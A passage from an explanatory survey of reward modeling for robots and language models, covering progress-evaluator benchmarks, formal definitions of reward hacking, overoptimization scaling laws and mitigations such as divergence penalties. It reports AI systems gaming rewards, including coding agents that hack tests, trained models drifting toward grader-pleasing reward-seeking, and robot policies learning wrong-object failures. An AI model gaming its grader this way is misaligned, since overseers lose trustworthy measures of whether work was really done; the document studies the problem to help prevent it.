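Liang and colleagues also built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the videos show failures that occur in practice. Annotators marked when each requirement of a task was met or lost. A program turned these marks into a progress score that falls when the robot undoes earlier progress. Four sets of videos separate success from things that usually accompany it.

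| Contrast | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | Wiping with an empty gripper | Score it below a run that removes the stain |
| Wrong object or place | Putting an object in the wrong place | Score it below a run that follows the instruction |
| Achievement later lost | Knocking over the shelf after putting books on it | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Hidden view | The camera doesn't show the decisive spot | Report that the view is insufficient |

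The study tested 27 evaluators: 19 versions of specialized models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that gives probabilities for fixed answers.

The strongest evaluators were good at ranking whole runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and two others gave their highest final score to the most complete run of a task at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. When Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked all the runs, the top tenth contained about twice as many fully successful runs as a random tenth.

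Evaluators were much worse at noticing when a robot lost progress. The study measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported losses that were real) with recall (the share of real losses that the evaluator reported):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best score when it received the whole video in order. Its precision was 0.736, but it missed about three in four losses (recall 0.244), so its F1 was 0.366. About one change in ten was a loss, so an evaluator that reported a loss every time would have an F1 of about 0.18. Several specialized models barely beat that, and some scored lower.

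### Why the usual metric misses the problem

Researchers often test progress scores with value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely the scores in a successful video correlate with elapsed time. A score that rises steadily gets a VOC near 1, regardless of why it rises. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a control that uses only elapsed time, not the video.

| Evaluator | VOC | Ranking of final results (Kendall's τ) | F1 for lost progress |
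|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8 billion parameters | 0.605 | 0.280 | 0.226 |
| VLAC-Cut, trained on failures and recoveries | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

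The control has a perfect VOC but cannot rank results or detect a loss. RoboReward has one of the higher VOCs among the specialized models but the lowest F1. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

The general-purpose models caught more losses but raised more false alarms when they compared two moments instead of receiving the whole video. For GPT-6.1 Sol, recall rose to 0.355 and precision fell to 0.326.

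Models had particular trouble detecting when a robot put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a dropped object, a misplaced one can look like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. General-purpose models were hardly more likely to report a loss of progress after a wrong placement than at other times. Specialized models did so more often, but none caught more than half of these errors.

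No evaluator in the study could indicate that its view was insufficient. Hiding the decisive part of the scene made nearly all of them less accurate. Even when no view showed the task at all, most evaluators that compared two moments still indicated progress. Adding cameras helped models that had a separate input for each camera. For example, the F1 score of the 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 rose from 0.242 to 0.316.

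### The case for recording bad behavior

One likely cause is the training data. A target of t/T equates elapsed time with progress, which is reasonable for an expert's video but wrong for a robot that drops something halfway. Artificial failures, such as videos played backward, also differ from real ones. A reversed video shows a cup rising from the floor into the gripper, whereas in a real drop the cup falls.

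In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that good evaluators need recordings of robots failing, working clumsily and behaving dangerously. They compared three evaluators, including Robo-Dopamine, with human judgments from RoboArena. The evaluators ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tasks that required a tool. In one of the team's own videos, the instruction was to lift a lid without touching a bowl, but all three evaluators' scores kept rising after the lid hit the bowl.

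The team then added examples of failure to the prompt of one evaluator, which used GPT-5. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failure improved accuracy by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The descriptions came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new tasks.

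Tian and colleagues also answer several objections:

- Vision-language models have already seen accidents on the internet. The reply is that such footage rarely shows robots or says how people would judge them.
- Cameras cannot detect force or touch. But people judged the same videos correctly without that information.
- A model could report its uncertainty instead. But it is hard to calibrate how often a model wrongly approves a failure without examples of failures.
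- Formal rules could replace learned scores. So far, such rules have been hard to write for the variety of the real world.

The later benchmark only partly supports the first objection. The three best general-purpose models detected losses of progress better than any specialized model, but several other general-purpose models did worse than many specialized ones, and even the best score was poor. Adding failures to the training data is also not enough, since VLAC-Cut had the best F1 of any specialized model with one camera but still missed most losses of progress. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest labeling failures by cause, such as a drop or a wrong destination, and training scores to fall when progress is lost. They also recommend checking each requirement of a task separately and letting models answer that they cannot tell.

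### Which uses current models can support

The strongest models rank whole runs well, which is all that is needed to choose the best of several finished runs or to filter training data. Using a model to choose among possible actions before the robot moves is riskier. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, an unsuitable evaluator cut a π₀ policy's simulated success to under a fifth on deliberately difficult instructions.

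A monitor for a working robot must detect failures as they happen, and one that misses three out of four losses is unreliable. Robometer averaged an F1 of 0.81 for detecting failures in 100 recorded runs, but 70 of those runs were failures. If failures count as the positive cases, calling every run a failure would score about 0.82.

Training is the most demanding use of these models because the policy changes in whatever way raises the score. The experiments with RoboReward and Robometer show that rewards from current models can be used to train a robot on short tasks, at least when the robot already succeeds sometimes and a person resets the scene. Although the models detect losses poorly, a policy can still improve as long as better attempts usually get higher rewards. But training may also lead the policy to cases in which the score is wrong. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a test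 in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase both successes and wrong-object failures. They conclude that no model they tested is ready to provide a reward at every step.

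## What happens when an agent optimizes an imperfect reward

A reward can match the true objective on almost everything people normally do and still produce bad behavior once an agent trains on it. Training favors the behavior that scores highest, including behavior that the reward scores too highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the training data. An agent can raise its score by increasing either one, and will increase whichever is easier.

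Suppose the courier's owner has records of 100 past trips, of which 49 took the path, 49 took the detour and 2 went through the flowers. Across these trips, returns under "−1 per step" and under the true reward have a correlation of 0.94, so the simple reward looks excellent. But a robot trained on it takes the short route through the flowers every time. Its true return is −7, which is worse than the recorded trips' average of −6.02.

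### Almost every pair of rewards can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching policies then improves one return and lowers the other.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen seems safe, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

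Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

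The proof is short if the agent can toss a coin at the start of a run and then stick to one policy:

1. An unhackable pair must have a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Let π(λ) follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Its return rises with λ under both rewards.
2. Any other policy π has the same return as π(a) under the first reward and the same return as π(b) under the second, for some a and b.
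3. If a is less than b, a mixture with λ between them beats π under the first reward and loses to it under the second, so the pair is hackable. The same argument works if a is greater than b.
4. For an unhackable pair, a and b are therefore equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose their actions afresh in each state. The result also holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered. But if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

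The definition is deliberately strict and counts disagreements of any size, including those about policies that no training run would find. A hackable reward can therefore be harmless in practice, but the theorem gives no way to tell which hackable rewards are harmless.

### Why correlation needs a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. A traffic planner might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. They therefore call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

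The reference policy excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and sets the level below which a result counts as hacking. Changing the reference policy can therefore change whether a result counts as hacking. If the courier had taken the detour, which returns −8, on every past trip, the robot in the flower bed would count as an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, on a language model, and in a small grid world. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing it without restraint pushed the true reward below the reference level. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars blocked a highway on-ramp. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to let cars merge, while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.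 Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reflect this behavior.

Their main theorem limits the damage according to how far the new policy π moves from the reference π₀:

( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ ( J̃(π) − J̃(π₀) ) / σ̃ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

Here J and J̃ are the returns under the true reward and the proxy, σ and σ̃ are the rewards' standard deviations under the reference policy, and ρ is their correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference did:

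χ² = E[ μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1 ]

where μ and μ₀ are the visit frequencies of the two policies and the average is over the new policy's visits. For the courier, with the choice of route as a single decision and the 100 recorded trips as the reference, the theorem gives:

| New policy | χ² | Change in proxy return | Guaranteed change in true return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the path | 1.04 | +1.92 | At least +1.24 | +2.02 |
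| Always the short route | 49 | +3.92 | At least −0.99 | −0.98 |

The short route gains more on the proxy, but the records contain too few examples of it for the theorem to rule out a loss.

### Stronger agents and fixed proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept each reward fixed and varied the agent. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some simulations, they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

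| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell as agents grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different quantity for the same concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sudden drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, came with a change in strategy. When the reward was average speed, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no reason to expect the change.

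Larger networks did not always do worse on the true objective. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks usually survived longer and scored more points in the game. The glucose result depends on what counts as the true objective. The proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, so larger networks failed by making the patient safer at greater expense, an outcome many patients would prefer.

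Most of the proxies still correlated positively with the true reward after training, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for average speed in the merging task. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for speed and commute time when a model of human driving produced the data. The two teams measured correlation differently, one over whole runs and the other over single moments, but the sign of a correlation can also depend on what is driving the cars.

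### The overoptimization curve

Measuring the true objective throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold model's scores.

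They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks one of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

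d = α / (2β)

with a gain of α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve gives:

| Answers per prompt | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

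For reinforcement learning, the curve is R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther from its starting point for the same gain, so d cannot be used to compare the two methods. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The team tested only two policy sizes, and the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, unlike many of Pan and colleagues' agents. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

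For the true reward to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned from moderately long answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Noise alone would not cause the decline. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in score would be noise, but the true reward would still rise.

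Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning, fitted it to methods in the DPO family using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and found a good fit.

These curves measure only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. If people label a misleading answer as good, the gold score rises too.

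### Success and failure rising together

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score eventually falls, but a robot's success rate can keep rising even as training makes a particular mistake more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was the success probability from Robometer, the robot evaluator trained on progress and comparisons, and Robometer's weights stayed fixed. The simulator recorded the actual outcomes, including wrong-object failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead.

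Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, followed by a test on 512 starting positions. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
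| Task completion measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0% after training on actual completion.

The usual check on a reward model would have missed this. Robometer scored a random success from the untrained policy higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures accomplished almost nothing and were easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

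Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which is also the starting point for DPO. Each attempt's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/λ). Under light optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes had to become more common. As a rough illustration, giving every attempt its group's average score and setting λ to 0.5 raises successes to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%. After the actual training, they were 27% and 25%.

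In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube while a decoy cube stood nearby. Before training, the team used the rule to predict more decoy stacks in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated decoy stacks in the other two.

Under strong optimization, the policy concentrates on the outcomes with the highest scores. In some further drawer runs, wrong-object failures scored highest, and success fell as the policy shifted toward them.

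### Language models and their graders

Automatic checks can fail in the same way when they accept wrong answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents for reward hacking. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, both showed explicit reward hacking in some cases. A language model judge detected the unambiguous cases well, and hidden extra tests improved detection very little. The study tested finished products, so it does not show how much of the behavior came from training on such checks.

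A faulty check doesn't always lead to hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Across many variations, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. This is consistent with the fact that reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit that the model sometimes tries.

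Rubrics and learned rewards leave more room for reward hacking. In ordinary training, a policy can exploit several of the judge's biases at once, which makes them hard to separate, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a controlled test environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one, covering 13 kinds of hacking. They tested eight reward models and found severe failures on particular kinds of hacking.

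A model could also learn a more general strategy than a single exploit, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. This reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, train a model on invented documents to make it believe that the grader prefers one behavior and that users or developers prefer another. They then count how often the model chooses each behavior.

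Both beliefs are necessary. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of a model that learns only that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python. If the model then starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too.

When the method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, later versions sided with the grader more often. This is evidence that training itself can strengthen reward-seeking, although it comes from one run of one model.

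More varied training may also encourage reward-seeking. An exploit for one coding task won't raise the reward in a negotiation, but working out what the grader rewards can raise it in both. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for divergence from the reference:

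maximize J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − ρ²)

For the courier, λ is about 0.70. The best policy then takes the path on about 90% of trips and the short route on the rest, for a true return of about −4.3.

The KL penalty in RLHF compares how likely the trained policy and the reference policy are to choose each action. For a single answer from a language model, this is equivalent to comparing the states the policies reach, but in longer tasks it isn't, because small differences in actions add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states each policy visits detects this drift. The chi-squared divergence also grows much faster than KL for behavior that is very rare under the reference policy.

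The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 16.9 |
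| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the pandemic simulation, however, even the better one achieved only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the true reward. Staying near the reference also rules out good policies that differ greatly from it. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each penalty at the strength that gave the most true reward. A designer without access to the true reward could not have identified that strength, although the chi-squared penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

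### Stopping early and using several reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have. Policies at the same distance from the initial policy had the same gold score with or without the penalty. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

The proxy score keeps rising after the true objective peaks, so knowing when to stop requires measuring the true objective separately. With a phase transition, that check may come too late. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's, but each detector performed close to chance or worse on at least one task. The drawer task had no safe stopping point, because wrong-object failures increased from the first checkpoint that Luo and colleagues evaluated.

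A designer can also optimize less by using the reward only to choose among finished attempts. Liang and colleagues found the best robot evaluators good enough for this.

An agent can use an ensemble of several reward models and act cautiously where they disagree, for example by using the lowest score. If three models put the courier's bed penalty at 1, 3 and 5, the short route's lowest return is −7 and the robot takes the path. But if their training data contained few flower beds and they put the penalty at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the lowest return is −3.5 and the robot drives through the flowers. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Robometer and RoboReward both gave wrong drawers above-average scores, so combining them would probably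 not have fixed the drawer task.

### New data and other sources

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimize, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. Their theory also suggests optimizing until the KL divergence reaches a level proportional to log M, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence. They selected and reweighted existing answers, and left policy training and tests with human preferences for later work.

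New comparisons are more useful when they cover the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining on new comparisons removes errors that appear when the policy's answers differ from those the reward model was trained on, but it does not remove ordinary noise in the labels.

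*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same idea to a flawed existing reward. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

To apply Luo and colleagues' rule, the designer runs the initial policy 120 to 512 times before training, labels the outcomes and checks whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and seven of those answers were predicted in advance. It can only find failures that the initial policy already makes and that someone thought to label.

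A program also repaired the reward without new labels. After each simulated attempt, it moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and rescored them with Robometer. Movement of the wrong drawer then earned nothing. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as when training on actual completion. The repair needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also made fewer wrong-object errors on the real arm. A simpler rule, which scored an attempt zero whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

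Combining different kinds of reward helps when their errors differ. Inverse reward design does this by treating a written reward as evidence about the intended one and remaining uncertain about unseen hazards. But a combination can also create a new exploit. In the Motif experiments with NetHack, agents learned the hallucination trick only when they trained on the task reward and the language model's preferences together.

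### How written, inferred and compared rewards fail

Suppose the courier discovers that it can throw the parcel over the flowers to the door. This takes one step and breaks whatever is inside. The reward for throwing the parcel depends on how the reward signal was derived.

A written reward of −1 per step and −5 per bed gives the throw a return of −1, the highest of any option, so the robot will throw every parcel. The mistake is easy to find by reading the formula, which has no term for damage. Adding one fixes the mistake, provided a sensor can detect damage and the designer gives the term a large enough weight.

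With a reward inferred from demonstrations, the result depends on whether the learner's model included throwing as a possible action. If it did not, the owner's trips along the path contain no information about throws, and the robot makes the same mistake as with the written reward. If the model did include throwing, the owner's refusal to throw is evidence, but a learner with features only for steps and beds will misinterpret it. To explain why the owner always takes four steps when one would do, maximum entropy IRL would set the penalty for a step at about 0.04 instead of 1, which would give the robot little reason to avoid the detour. Pan, Gao, Luo and their colleagues did not test inferred rewards, so their measurements do not show how quickly such rewards fail under optimization.

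A reward model trained on comparisons would also overrate the throw at first, because its training comparisons include no throws. If people keep judging new clips, their judgments can correct the model after the first broken parcel, but a fixed reward model will keep rewarding throws. Further comparisons don't help if the clips show only a closed box at the door, because the owner can't see the damage and will prefer the throw too.

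## How surveys group and compare the methods

Each survey sorts methods by the features that matter for its own question, so the same method can appear under several labels. For example, a courier robot's reward of −1 per step and −5 per flower bed could come from its owner or from GPT-4. The robot would behave the same way in both cases, but some surveys would put the two rewards in different groups.

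### What the classifications sort by

Yu and colleagues classify each method by its source (a person or a foundation model), its mechanism (extrinsic or intrinsic) and its type of feedback (demonstration, goal or preference). Maximum entropy IRL and Constitutional AI are both extrinsic, but the first uses demonstrations from people and the second uses preferences from a foundation model. They count curiosity rewards as human although nobody gives feedback, presumably because a person wrote the formula.

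Two surveys of robotics also group methods by the source of the signal, but they divide the sources differently. *Physical AI* (2026) separates functions of measured quantities, judgments fitted to examples, and pretrained models. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers about 150 "verifiers", which are methods that score a robot's behavior. It groups them by whether the judgment comes from a person, a rule fixed in advance, a neural network, or a signal that the robot's own models already compute, such as the policy's uncertainty about its next action. Using that uncertainty takes almost no extra computation, but it shows how familiar the situation is to the policy, not whether the task succeeded.

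Other surveys cover one source in detail. Arora and Doshi sort IRL methods by their mathematics (margins, entropy, Bayesian updating, or classification and regression) and again by the difficulty they reduce, such as ambiguous rewards or high computing costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves out demonstrations, except where a method combines them with interactive feedback, and describes feedback by six attributes:

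- how many attempts the person judges at once
- whether the person watches, acts or shares control
- whether the feedback covers a step, a segment or a whole run
- whether it concerns the behavior itself or abstract features of it
- whether the person gives it deliberately
- whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe, or is simply pursuing their own goal

Foundation models can do more than provide rewards, so Schoepp and colleagues classify them by role. As an agent, the model chooses actions. As a planner, it sets intermediate goals. As a reward, it either writes a reward function in code or acts as (or helps train) a reward model that outputs a number.

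*A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025) groups methods by whether the reward is used during training, while the model generates an answer, or afterward. One reward model can be used at several stages. RARO's critic, for example, was used first to train a language model and then to choose among its answers. The stage also affects how well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance. Scores on RewardBench 2 were much better at predicting success in choosing answers than success in training.

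The remaining two robot surveys look at what an evaluator produces. Liang and colleagues group evaluators into five families, based on the question that the output answers. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify evaluators by the evidence they receive, how the designer specifies the goal, and whether the output is a score, a change in progress, a ranking or a reward function. They separately classify how each evaluator is built.

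### The same methods in five schemes

The table shows where five methods fall. A dash means that the survey does not cover the method.

| Method | Yu and colleagues | Schoepp and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, by output | Wan and colleagues, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | AI, extrinsic, preference | Reward model | Relative | Ranking | Neural network |
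| VLM-RM | AI, extrinsic, goal | Reward model | Absolute progress | Score | Neural network |
| Text2Reward | AI, but missing from the summary table | Reward function | Outside the 114 methods | Reward function | Rule |
| Motif | AI, intrinsic | – | – | – | Neural network |
| Christiano and colleagues' method | Human, extrinsic, preference | – | Outside the 114 methods | – | Person |

The surveys disagree about Text2Reward because the author of its criterion is different from the judge that applies it. GPT-4 writes the reward code, so the source is AI. During training, the code scores every step without calling GPT-4, so Wan and colleagues count it as a rule. Liang and colleagues leave it out because they study evaluators that can judge many tasks, while Text2Reward produces a new reward for each task. It is also missing from the summary table by Yu and colleagues, probably because the table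 has no category for rewards written by either a person or a model.

*Physical AI* groups Eureka, which writes code, with VLM-RM because both use pretrained models. But Eureka needs access to the simulator's variables, while VLM-RM needs a camera image, so someone choosing a method for a real robot would learn more from the classification schemes that separate them.

The survey by Yu and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it separates Motif and RL-VLM-F, which learn in nearly the same way. In both, a foundation model compares pairs, and a network learns a reward from those choices using the Bradley–Terry model. Wan and colleagues trace this approach to Motif, although Constitutional AI had already trained a reward model on a language model's choices in 2022. Yu and colleagues classify Motif as intrinsic and list no feedback type for intrinsic rewards, so a reader who searches their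 table for preference-based methods will miss Motif.

"Intrinsic" describes how a designer uses a reward, not how the reward was learned. When Müller and Kudenko tested RL-VLM-F, they added a task reward to its score, so the score played much the same role as Motif's reward. Surveys differ on how to classify ELLM, which prompts a language model to suggest goals and rewards the agent for reaching them. Yu and colleagues call it intrinsic, while Schoepp and colleagues call it a reward model that also plans.

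The surveys agree on how VLM-RM works but describe its output differently. The term "absolute progress" describes how a designer would interpret the similarity score and doesn't imply that the score is accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores are closer to a rough semantic guess than a calibrated measure of progress.

A label can also lead designers to use a method for a purpose it does not support. Zhang and colleagues describe RoboReward's five grades as progress scores, while Liang and colleagues place it in the outcome family because it grades the end of a run. A designer relying on the first description might use RoboReward to monitor a robot as it works, although it detects lost progress poorly.

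### The meanings of "proxy"

In the narrow sense, a proxy reward is computed from something measurable that stands in for the true objective, such as the courier's step count. Yu and colleagues use "proxy" more broadly, for any reward model of the desired objective. By that definition, a network fitted to the owner's comparisons is also a proxy. Studies of overoptimization often use this broad sense when they contrast a proxy with the true reward.

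Schoepp and colleagues use the term "proxy reward model" for a language model that stands in for a reward function, as GPT-3 did in Kwon and colleagues' study.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "proxy rewards" in another sense, to mean partial or inaccurate reward functions that people give as feedback after watching an agent. If the courier's owner sees crushed tulips and adds a penalty for flower beds, that penalty is a proxy reward in this sense, even if its size is still wrong.

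Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments show that agents can exploit a reward learned from human judgments. A reader who knows only the narrow sense of "proxy" might not realize that warnings about agents exploiting proxies apply to such rewards too.

### Four sources of reward compared

The next table uses findings from the individual studies to compare the sources on practical grounds. Reward code from a language model is in the last row, although once written it works like a formula in the first row.

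| Source | Human effort | Need for a simulator | What stays undetermined | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Choosing quantities once, then adjusting their weights | High if the formula uses exact positions, low for a step count or an answer check | How to treat things that were absent when the designer tested the reward | The formula omits something or gives it the wrong weight |
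| Inferred from demonstrations | Expert demonstrations, or records of what people already do | Early methods need the transition probabilities; some later ones can practice on a real robot | The exact size of a penalty, if the expert always acts optimally | A missing feature or a wrong model of the expert distorts the reward |
| Fitted to human comparisons | Three to five seconds per pair of short clips, for hundreds or thousands of pairs | None for the judgments, but training needs many attempts | The value of anything the clips do not show | The agent finds behavior that the reward model overrates or that only looks good |
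| Given by a foundation model | A description of the goal, plus checks of the result | High for most reward code, low for judging images or text | Anything the prompt, log or camera leaves out | The model repeats the same mistake, such as rewarding the wrong drawer |

The human effort a method requires depends heavily on what data already exists. Google already had records of 110 million trips, which would have been extremely expensive to collect for a study. Hand-written rewards take little effort unless someone has to correct them. Most of the driving rewards that Knox, Allievi and colleagues compared needed correcting, although specialists had written them.

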